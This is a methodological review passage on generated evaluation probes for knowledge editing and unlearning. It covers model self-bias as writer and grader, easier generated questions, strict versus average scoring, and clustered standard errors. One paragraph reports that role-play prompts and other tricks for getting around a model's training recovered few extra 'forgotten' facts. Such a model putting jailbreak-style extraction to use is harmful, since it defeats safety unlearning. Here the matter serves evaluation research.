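Open answers need a grader, and builders sometimes use the generator as the grader. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated the two roles on a machine translation task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little training data (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo), and all three translated every text into English.

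Their measure uses ranks from 1 (best) to 3:

> bias = model's average rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the other models' benchmarks

A negative value means a model does better on its own benchmark. To isolate the effect of test writing, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues had an independent program, MetricX-QE, score the translations. To isolate the effect of grading, they had the models grade translations of human-written texts.

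| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Graded the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Did both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

When a model both wrote and graded the test, it came first on its own benchmark in all three cases. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound. Adding grading to test writing did increase the bias for every model, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 were more biased when they only graded than when they did both. Grading therefore looks like the bigger problem, though the comparison is rough because the texts differed between the two conditions.

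The measure probably exaggerates the bias somewhat. Claude's benchmark favours Claude, which lowers Gemini's rank on that benchmark and makes Gemini's own benchmark appear to favour Gemini more than it does. With only three models, this effect could be large.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues attribute much of the bias from test writing to low diversity. Their prompt varied the topic, length and style, yet each model's texts resembled each other more than they resembled the other models' texts. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts, phrases kept repeating, sometimes dozens of times. Gemini was better than the other models at turning its own broken texts into normal English.

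To test this explanation, they compared the 50 most similar texts by each model with the 50 least similar. With MetricX-QE as the scorer, the bias shrank from −0.240 on the most similar texts to −0.170 on the least similar for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.205 to 0.045 for Claude. (The paper describes the effect as weakest for Claude, but by these figures it was strongest.) When the models also graded, the bias shrank more for Gemini (from −0.400 to −0.250) but less for Claude (from −0.685 to −0.600), and it hardly changed for GPT-4.1.

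The models were much less biased when they wrote the texts in English, which they know well. This is partly reassuring for English benchmarks such as UnFine, but in another experiment, which used open-ended chatbot questions, GPT-4.1 was about as biased in English (−0.205) as in Bemba (−0.218).

They also found that models wrote texts that were easier to translate when they had to supply a translation along with each text. The effect was large for Gemini in Bemba and small for Claude. This finding applies to any generator that writes a question and its answer together. For example, a generator that writes five question-answer pairs in one call could avoid facts that are hard to ask about or answer briefly.

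### Human and generated questions about the same passages

Yuan and colleagues' generators had only a description of the task, whereas a generator of probes works from a passage. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) also used passages in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*. They had an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of CondaQA, which tests reasoning about negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. Both are reading-comprehension datasets that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages.

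Both datasets also contain *edits*, which are small changes to a passage or question that test whether a model follows the reasoning. For example, one passage says that a fire destroyed most of a man's possessions but not his guitar or car. One edit puts the guitar among the destroyed items, which changes the answer to "Was he able to use his guitar after the fire?" A model that answers every version correctly is unlikely to be guessing.

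The instructions written for crowdworkers made poor prompts, so Gill and colleagues wrote new ones that had GPT-4 Turbo work through several smaller steps, write eight candidate questions and keep the first to pass a series of filters. After each revision, one of the researchers checked 16 results against the original guidelines. The final prompt for DROP produced 16 valid questions out of 16, but only 88.7% were valid in a larger sample of about 100. A prompt that passes a check of 16 questions may therefore still produce about one invalid question in ten. For CondaQA, 72.8% of the questions were valid.

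Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared generated questions and edits with human-written ones without knowing which were which. They judged whether each was valid and which followed the guidelines better.

| Material | Generated: valid | Human-written: valid |
|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 64.5% | 58.1% |
| CondaQA edits that reword the negation | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| CondaQA edits that change what is negated | 64.5% | 61.3% |
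| CondaQA edits that remove the negation | 83.9% | 90.3% |
| DROP questions | 81.2% | 78.1% |
| DROP edits that add a reasoning step | 78.1% | 84.4% |

Each percentage is based on only 31 or 32 items, so the difference for CondaQA questions is only two questions. Overall, the generated material looked about as good as the human material. Gill and colleagues think the generated material had a slight advantage because it was simpler and followed the guidelines more literally, while crowdworkers sometimes added their own touches.

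But the generated questions were easier to answer. For this comparison, Gill and colleagues used only the generated questions that they considered valid and for which at least two of three annotators gave the same answer. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and a word-overlap score (F1) for DROP.

| Tested model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
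| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

All five models scored higher on the generated questions, by an average of 6.8 points on CondaQA and 20.8 on DROP. The order of the models stayed the same on DROP, but on CondaQA GPT-4o moved from last place to first. CondaQA had only about 60 generated questions, so chance could explain some of the reordering.

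The DROP gap is probably too large, because the human-written questions in this comparison, which other researchers had previously chosen for edits, were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. The requirement that annotators agree on the answer may also have removed some of the harder generated questions. The human-written CondaQA questions were harder too, and they averaged 27 words, against 18 for the generated ones.

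Results for the edits were more mixed. The strictest CondaQA measure requires correct answers for the original passage and all three edited versions. On this measure, the three OpenAI models gained 6 to 11 points on the generated material, while Qwen lost 1 and Llama lost 15. The generator was also an OpenAI model, so this could be self-bias extending to a whole model family. But the evidence is weak, because the generated set had only 44 such groups of passages and the OpenAI models had no special advantage in the DROP question scores.

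Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, also compared human-written questions with model-written ones. They tested systems that search a collection of documents before answering, and GPT-4o wrote 100 questions from the documents in each of four collections. The generated questions were again easier. When the researchers varied the search settings and kept the language model fixed, the two sets of questions gave much the same ranking. When they kept the settings fixed and compared five language models, the two rankings often disagreed and sometimes pointed in opposite directions.

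This difference is encouraging for UnFine, which mainly compares editing methods applied to the same model. But editing methods differ from one another more than search settings do, and they can change how a model words its answers. Van Elburg and colleagues also ranked only four or five systems in each experiment, too few for firm conclusions.

### Diversity, difficulty and correct answers

Some weaknesses of generated tests respond well to better prompting. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* first gave GPT-4o mini a plain request for questions and then added improvements one by one. The complete method is called BenchMaker, and Yuan and colleagues later used it to generate the tests in their study of self-bias. In mathematics, the plain request had three main weaknesses:

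- **Faithfulness**, meaning clear questions with correct answers, was 0.665 on a scale where the human-written test has a score of 1.
- The vocabulary was less varied than in the human-written test.
- Difficulty was almost beyond the model's control. When GPT-4o mini had to write questions at ten levels of difficulty, the requested level had a rank correlation of only 0.109 with how often other models got the question wrong. In language understanding, the correlation was 0.021.

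Assigning a random topic and other attributes to each question made the vocabulary more varied, but models still tended to get the same questions right and wrong, so the test was no broader in what it measured. This is a reason not to treat varied wording as evidence of varied content. Faithfulness also fell slightly.

Two checks then raised faithfulness to the human level. GPT-4o mini checked its work after each step of writing a question and later answered the finished question several times. If its most common answer differed from the label, it compared the reasoning behind the two and chose one. The average error rate on the hardest questions fell from 0.628 to 0.515. Some of them had apparently looked hard only because their labels were wrong.

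Having GPT-4o mini take the test gave a much better estimate of difficulty than asking it how hard the questions were. The share of its answers that disagreed with the label correlated with the true difficulty at 0.403. BenchMaker uses this estimate to pick hard questions as examples for the next round, and it also uses written strategies for making questions harder. These steps raised the error rate on the hardest questions to 0.768, about the same as for the human-written test, but faithfulness fell back to 0.930.

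BenchMaker's scores correlated with scores on human-written questions at 0.935 in mathematics and 0.967 in language understanding, compared with 0.687 and 0.850 for the plain request. These correlations are higher than those in the Silencer study, which used far fewer questions per subject and a different group of models. A high correlation doesn't rule out self-bias, because a test can rank most models correctly and still favour one of them.

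### What carries over to probes from a reference text

The following is mostly inference, because the studies above used multiple-choice questions, translations or questions that require reasoning, while UnFine asks for short facts.

Writing probes from a fixed source should remove much of the bias from wrong labels. The model that writes them can copy each answer from the passage, where the builder can check it, whereas a model that writes mathematics questions has to work out the answer. Some wrong answers still get through, such as a date that belongs to another event. But these errors come from misreading a passage that the tested model doesn't see, so the tested model is unlikely to repeat them.

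Yuan and colleagues' estimates for style and domain imply that self-bias would be about 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding if wrong labels had no effect. At an average score of 60%, that is roughly one to three percentage points. These figures are a guess from a different kind of question, but they suggest that self-bias should be small in a carefully checked probe set.

The generator still determines which facts are tested and the style and difficulty of the questions. It may tend to select facts that are easy to ask about, which would leave the same facts untested for every model. Its questions may also identify their subject more clearly than a real user's would. Both biases would inflate every model's score.

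UnFine's published results have no self-bias in the strict sense, because neither of the tested models wrote any of the questions. A related bias could favour FABLE on UnFine-CF and UnFine-MQ. GPT-4o wrote both FABLE's training questions and the test questions in these two sets, so they may share a style.

### Direct tests with newer generators

*IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant direct test. Qwen-Plus wrote all the questions in this industrial knowledge benchmark from source texts. To see whether this favoured Qwen models, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 write 300 new questions from 100 of those texts, using the same template. Twelve models answered both sets.

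The two Qwen models scored 2.2 points lower on Qwen's questions than on Claude's, while the other ten scored 0.5 points higher. The difference between the groups was −2.6 points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 1.1), so a Qwen advantage of much more than one point is unlikely. The average score over all 12 models was about 74.5% on both sets. The rank correlation between the sets was 0.79, and most changes in rank were in the middle of the table, where models had similar scores. No Claude model took part, so the test can't show whether Claude's questions favour Claude.

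These were multiple-choice questions, which differ from probes because the generator also writes the wrong options. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) uses questions that are closer to short-answer ones. The questions in its benchmark, RetailBridge, are about a simulated shop's records, and the answers include sums of money and product names. The average score ranged from 0.392 to 0.428 across three generators from 2026, but the rankings of the tested systems were nearly identical (a concordance of 0.987, where 1 means full agreement). No family of models had a significant advantage on its own generator's questions. However, the tested systems look up the answers, while an edited model has to recall them.

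*EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark on epidemiology, had a second model write new questions for 50 articles in each of its three parts. The tested models ranked in mostly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92, 0.76 and 1.00 excluding the Qwen models. The new questions were somewhat harder in two of the parts, and *EpiQAL* rightly treats the check as preliminary.

All three results suggest that self-bias is small when a good generator works from a source. But none covers short factual answers given from memory and scored by string matching. That case would be easy to test on UnFine, and until somebody does, the size of the bias there is a matter of judgement.

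### Why rankings can survive when scores don't

RetailBridge's average score changed with the generator while the ranking hardly moved. To see why, write each model's observed score as a sum:

> observed score = true score + shared bias + the model's own bias

Here the true score is what the model would get on an ideal set of questions. The shared bias is the same for every model, so subtracting one score from another removes it. If easy questions add 15 points to every model's score, models with true scores of 40 and 50 get 55 and 65. The order and the gap are right, but 65 is much too high as an estimate of the percentage of facts that the second model knows.

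Faulty questions work in a similar way, as *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* shows. Suppose a share *K* of the questions is faulty, and every model has the same chance *p* of getting credit on a faulty question:

> observed score = (1 − K) × true score + K × p

The measured gap between two models is then (1 − *K*) times the true gap. If 10% of the questions are faulty and neither model gets credit for them, true scores of 60 and 50 become 54 and 45. The order stays the same, but the smaller gap is harder to tell from chance.

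Self-bias breaks the assumption that *p* is the same for every model. If the generator is one of the tested models, has a true score of 55, and repeats its own mistakes on half of the faulty questions, it scores 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 50 = 54.5. A model with a true score of 58 that gets no credit on the faulty questions scores 52.2, so the weaker model ranks higher.

A shared bias can also damage a ranking if it is large enough. For example, when the questions are so easy that every model scores between 96 and 98, the models' order is mostly due to chance.

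### Checking a probe set for generator bias

The following procedure separates the shared bias from the bias towards particular models:

1. Choose about 100 passages at random. Give them to a second generator from a different family, with the same prompt and the same filters. If possible, avoid any family that is among the tested models.
2. Have a person write about 100 questions on 50 of these passages without looking at the generated ones. The person should follow the same rules about answer length but choose the facts freely. At five minutes per question, this takes about a day.
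3. Test every model on all three sets, and use the same scorer throughout. In editing research, ask all the questions about a passage after the same edit, each in a fresh conversation, so that no edit has to be repeated.
4. Compare the scores on the passages that the sets have in common. The average change over all models estimates the difference in difficulty.
5. For each family that includes a generator, calculate how much better its models do on their own generator's questions than on the other generator's. Subtract the same difference for the unrelated models. A clearly positive result is a sign of self-bias.
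6. Compare the rankings, and check whether the models that changed places had similar scores to begin with.

If changing the generator shifts the scores but not the models' ranking, the set is suitable for comparing models or editing methods, and the scores should be published with the generator's name. If a model family has an advantage on questions it wrote, the simplest remedy is to mix equal numbers of questions from several generators, as in Silencer.

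The two generated sets may also agree with each other and differ from the handwritten one. Generators from different companies can share a bias toward short, clear questions about names and dates, and comparing their questions with each other won't reveal it. In that case, the handwritten questions are the better measure of the model's knowledge, and the builder should write more of them.

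## Combining several probes and stating the uncertainty

Evaluators have to combine the results of several probes into one score, and the same answers can count as a success or a failure depending on how they combine them. They should also estimate the score's uncertainty, which is easy to get wrong because probes about the same text tend to succeed or fail together.

### Average, all correct, or at least one correct

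Suppose a builder asks for Mira Kovan's birthplace in five wordings and the model correctly answers "Lund" to four of them. The average score is 80%. The fact counts as unknown if all five answers must be correct, but as known if one correct answer is enough.

The average estimates how often a user would get the right answer with a randomly chosen wording, so it suits most comparisons between methods. It's less suitable when people have to rely on an edit. If a hospital has edited a model to give a new maximum dose, four right answers out of five is a bad result, so the builder should require all five to be correct.

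Unlearning needs the opposite rule, because a single answer that reveals the fact is enough to show that it has failed. (The "at least one" rule can also help to diagnose a failed edit. If a model gives the new fact under one wording in five, the fact is in there somewhere and the problem is retrieval.)

The choice of rule matters more as the number of probes grows. If an edited model has a 90% chance of answering each of five probes correctly, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it answers all five correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If an unlearned model has a 10% chance of revealing a fact on each of five probes, again with independent outcomes, the chance that it reveals it at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

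Outcomes are rarely independent, though. A model that fails one wording is more likely to fail the next, because it may lack the fact. The table shows how much this can matter.

| How the five outcomes are related | All correct (90% chance each) | Fact revealed at least once (10% chance each) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 59% | 41% |
| Identical for 30% of facts, independent for the rest | 68% | 32% |
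| Always identical | 90% | 10% |
| At most one probe differs from the others | 50% | 50% |

The last row is the worst case and is unlikely in practice. But the averages are the same in every row, so nobody can work out the other two scores from an average. For example, FABLE's hit rate on UnFine-UnKE is 53.31%. If every passage had five questions with one key phrase each, the model could be answering all five correctly for about 4% of passages (if the outcomes are independent) or for 53% (if they are always identical).

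When a probe set covers several facts with several wordings each, it's best to apply the strict "all correct" rule to the wordings of each fact and then report the percentage of facts that pass. Applying the rule across different facts tests whether the model has learned the whole passage. This is legitimate but much harder, and long passages will fail more often simply because they have more probes.

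UnFine's hit rate gives more weight to questions with more key phrases. According to Wu and colleagues, who follow UnFine's code, the scorer pools all the key phrases for a passage and calculates the share it finds. If four questions have one key phrase each and a fifth has four, the fifth accounts for half of the passage's score. They also say that matching ignores case and allows gaps between the words of a phrase, which is more lenient than the substring formula in the benchmark's paper.

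### When a fact counts as forgotten

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, apply the strict rule to unlearning. Their benchmark, SUITE, has four topics for a model to forget: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Gemini 3 Pro extracted 25 facts about each topic, and the researchers checked them with ChatGPT and by hand. Each fact has three types of question:

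| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct | How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart? |
| Reverse | Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? |
| Indirect | After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur? |

Each question has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank variants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training variants and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test variants, so the unlearned model can't pass just by recognizing one generator's style. Indirect questions appear only in the test. A fact counts as forgotten only if a judge model finds that no query reveals it.

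To see what simpler tests miss, Peleg and colleagues used several methods to make Llama-3.2-3B forget the Challenger disaster, training it only on direct questions about the facts to be forgotten. They then repeated the training with SUITE's full training set, which adds reverse questions and a wider range of facts the model should keep. The table gives the percentage of the 25 facts that the model still revealed. The first four result columns are for training on direct questions only.

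| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any type | Any type, after training on SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 12 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 92 | 36 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on unwanted text in a random direction, looks almost perfect on direct questions, but indirect questions reveal another 19 facts and reverse questions reveal all 25. Averaging the three types would give about 60%, which suggests that the method partly worked, but under the stricter rule the model has forgotten none of the facts.

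NPO and PDU mostly fail on reverse questions, but adding these questions to the training helps a great deal. NPO's score on them, where lower is better, falls from 92% to 0%. This is encouraging for NPO, but reverse questions are then no longer a new kind of question for the model. Indirect questions are still new to it, and adding them to the direct questions raises the share of facts NPO reveals from 8% to 12%, which is only one more fact.

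The reverse scores are mostly close to 0% or 100%, probably because the 25 reverse questions about a topic all have nearly the same answer. A model that can still say "Challenger" may get nearly all of them right, and one that has learned never to say it will get them all wrong. The 25 results therefore contain much less information than answers to 25 unrelated questions would.

A drawback of the strict rule is that the score depends on the number of queries. Three types with 15 variants each make 45 queries per fact, and Peleg and colleagues ask each query with and without other questions about the topic in the prompt, which makes 90. If each query had an independent 1% chance of revealing a fact, about 60% of the facts would count as remembered. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of answers would have the same effect. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they come from similar numbers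 of queries and judges with similar error rates.

The queries seem to overlap so much that adding more changes little. After the models had unlearned all four topics in sequence, the researchers added queries in French and Spanish, role-playing prompts and other tricks for getting around a model's training, which raised the share of remembered facts by at most two percentage points for any method. This is good evidence that, at least for these models, SUITE's ordinary questions already recover most of what a determined user could get by rephrasing.

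Peleg and colleagues report a model's average score on the facts it should keep, but an average can hide severe damage to facts close to the forgotten topic. After JensUn++ had trained the model on direct questions only, its overall score on the facts to be kept fell from 51.1% to 47.1%. But on facts about the Challenger shuttle unrelated to the disaster, such as the year of its first flight, its score fell from 44% to zero. Reports should give separate scores for the facts closest to the forgotten topic alongside the average.

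### Probes about one text are not independent

In a benchmark with 1,000 texts and five probes per text, the results for each text are related, so calculating the uncertainty as if there were 5,000 independent observations would be wrong. In UnFine, all the probes about a passage test the same edit. If the edit fails, or if the model confuses the subject with somebody else, most of the answers about that passage will be wrong. The generator may also have made the questions about one passage unusually easy.

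The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this dependence. It is the correlation between the results of two probes about the same text. It is 0 if the probes are independent and 1 if all probes about a text always have the same result.

Suppose each probe has variance σ², and a text has *m* probes. The variance of their sum consists of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the text's average:

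> variance of a text's average = (σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which dependence increases the variance. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, increases by the square root of that factor.

With 1,000 texts, five probes each and a 50% success rate, the naive calculation gives:

> √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 5,000) = 0.0071, or 0.71 percentage points

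If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The corrected standard error is 0.71 × √2.2, or 1.05 points. The 5,000 probes give the same precision as about 2,270 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.1 points instead of ±1.4.

On a limited budget, adding texts makes the average much more precise than adding probes per text. With 1,000 texts, increasing the number of probes per text from five to 20 adds 15,000 questions but only reduces the standard error from 1.05 to 0.92, and no number of probes can bring it below 0.87. Adding another 1,000 texts with five probes each takes only 5,000 more questions and reduces the standard error from 1.05 to 0.74. More probes per text are still useful for coverage.

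### Two very different uncertainties for UnFine

Wu and colleagues report standard errors for their hit rates on UnFine, nearly all between 0.7 and 1.3 points. For example, LoRA has a hit rate of 43.8 ± 1.1 on UnFine-UnKE with Llama-3.1-8B. They don't say how they calculated the standard errors, but the values are about what a calculation over whole texts would give. With 1,000 texts and roughly five questions each, a standard error of 1.1 points implies a ρ of around 0.35.

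Wang and colleagues report much smaller ± values for the same benchmark, such as 53.31 ± 0.23 for FABLE, but don't define them. The ± is very unlikely to be a standard error over passages. A standard error of 0.23 over 1,000 passages would require the hit rates of individual passages to have a standard deviation of only about 7 points (0.23 × √1,000). With five independent questions per passage and a 53% success rate, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 22 points.

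The "±" of 0.23 could describe the variation between repeated runs, but the unedited Llama3-8B also has a "±" of 0.10, and it has no edit that could vary between runs. More likely, 0.23 is the standard deviation between passages on a scale from 0 to 1, printed beside an average on a scale from 0 to 100. It would then mean 23 points, close to the 22 expected by chance. This is a guess, but it would give a believable standard error of 23 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.7 points.

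The difference matters for close comparisons. UnKE with FABLE's training questions beat FABLE by 0.80 points, and both hit rates have a "±" of 0.23. If that were the standard error and the scores were independent, the gap would be about 2.5 times its standard error, which most researchers would treat as a real difference. If each score's standard error is about one point, the gap is 0.6 times its standard error, and the methods are practically tied. FABLE's lead of almost 33 points over plain UnKE is a real difference in either case.

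### Resampling whole texts

The design effect formula is useful for planning, but a builder who already has the results doesn't need to estimate ρ. The simplest way to get the standard error is to calculate one score per text and divide the standard deviation of these scores by the square root of the number of texts. This already accounts for the dependence between probes on the same text.

Resampling, or *bootstrapping*, is more flexible because it works with any rule for combining probes:

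1. Calculate the score for each text with the chosen rule.
2. Draw as many texts as the benchmark contains, at random and with replacement, so that some texts appear several times and others not at all. Whenever a text is drawn, keep all of its probes.
3. Calculate the overall score for this sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the scores. The middle 95% of them form the confidence interval.

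Drawing individual probes instead of texts would break up the groups and bring back the interval that is too narrow.

To compare two methods, the builder should draw the *same* texts for both and record the difference between their scores each time. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the evidence favours one method. This paired comparison is usually much more precise than comparing two separate intervals, because a difficult passage tends to lower both scores and has little effect on the difference:

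> variance of the difference = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors and *r* is the correlation between the methods' scores on the same texts. Suppose one method leads by two points, both standard errors are one point and *r* is 0.6. Ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of 1.41 for the difference and an interval from −0.8 to 4.8, which includes zero. Accounting for the pairing reduces the standard error to 0.89 and gives an interval from 0.2 to 3.8, which is narrow enough to detect the lead. Published averages aren't enough for the paired analysis, so it helps if researchers release the score for every text.

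Resampling can't measure the uncertainty when a method has a perfect score. After training with JensUn++ on SUITE, the model revealed none of the 25 Challenger facts, so every resample would also contain zero failures and the interval would run from zero to zero. An exact calculation is better. A model that remembered 11% of such facts would still have about a 5% chance of revealing none in a random sample of 25, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

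With only 25 facts, each one is worth four percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence. After training on direct questions only, JensUn revealed three facts and JensUn++ revealed one. Even if that one was among the three, the methods differ on just two facts. If they were equally good, both differences would favour the same method half the time by chance, so this comparison isn't good evidence that JensUn++ is better. The gap between RMU's 25 facts and GradDiff's four is large enough to be good evidence of a difference.

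Peleg and colleagues have more data from the test in which models forgot all four topics in sequence. Llama then revealed 3% of 100 facts with JensUn++ and 14% with JensUn. But facts about one topic form a group, like probes about one text, and all three of JensUn++'s failures were in the Britney Spears topic, the last in the sequence. Resampling four topics would give a very unreliable interval, so it is better to publish the four scores separately and test more topics before making a general claim about the method.

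An interval computed by resampling the texts covers only the uncertainty from the choice of texts. It doesn't include the randomness of the edit or the scorer's errors, and it can't correct for unrepresentative questions. Repeating the edits with different random seeds would help with the randomness of the edit, but if every question is too easy, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

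### How often benchmark papers report uncertainty

Most benchmark papers don't include any of these calculations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 29 reviewers sometimes disagreed about the same article (the average agreement across questions was 0.524, where 1 is perfect), so the exact percentage is uncertain. But only very large errors would change the conclusion that most of these articles compared scores without either method. The review ends with 2024, and practice may have improved since.

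Bean and colleagues recommend that builders report the sample size and an estimate of the uncertainty in every main score, and justify the sample's *statistical power*, the chance of detecting a real difference. For the paired comparison above, 1,000 texts would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.5 points. Detecting a one-point difference with the same probability would take over 6,000 texts. A builder who expects methods to differ by a point should do this calculation before generating the probes.

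They also recommend random or stratified sampling. Only 17.1% of the articles used random sampling for at least some of their questions, while 27.0% relied at least partly on whatever data was convenient. The builder of a probe set can draw texts at random from a defined collection, or fix the number from each subject area and draw at random within it. Without a defined collection, it's unclear what population a confidence interval refers to.

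Another recommendation is to include variations known to affect language models' answers, such as different phrasings of the same question. For UnFine, a few hundred passages with three wordings per fact would be enough to estimate how often models can retrieve a fact reliably. Resampling would still be by passage, with all of a passage's wordings kept together.
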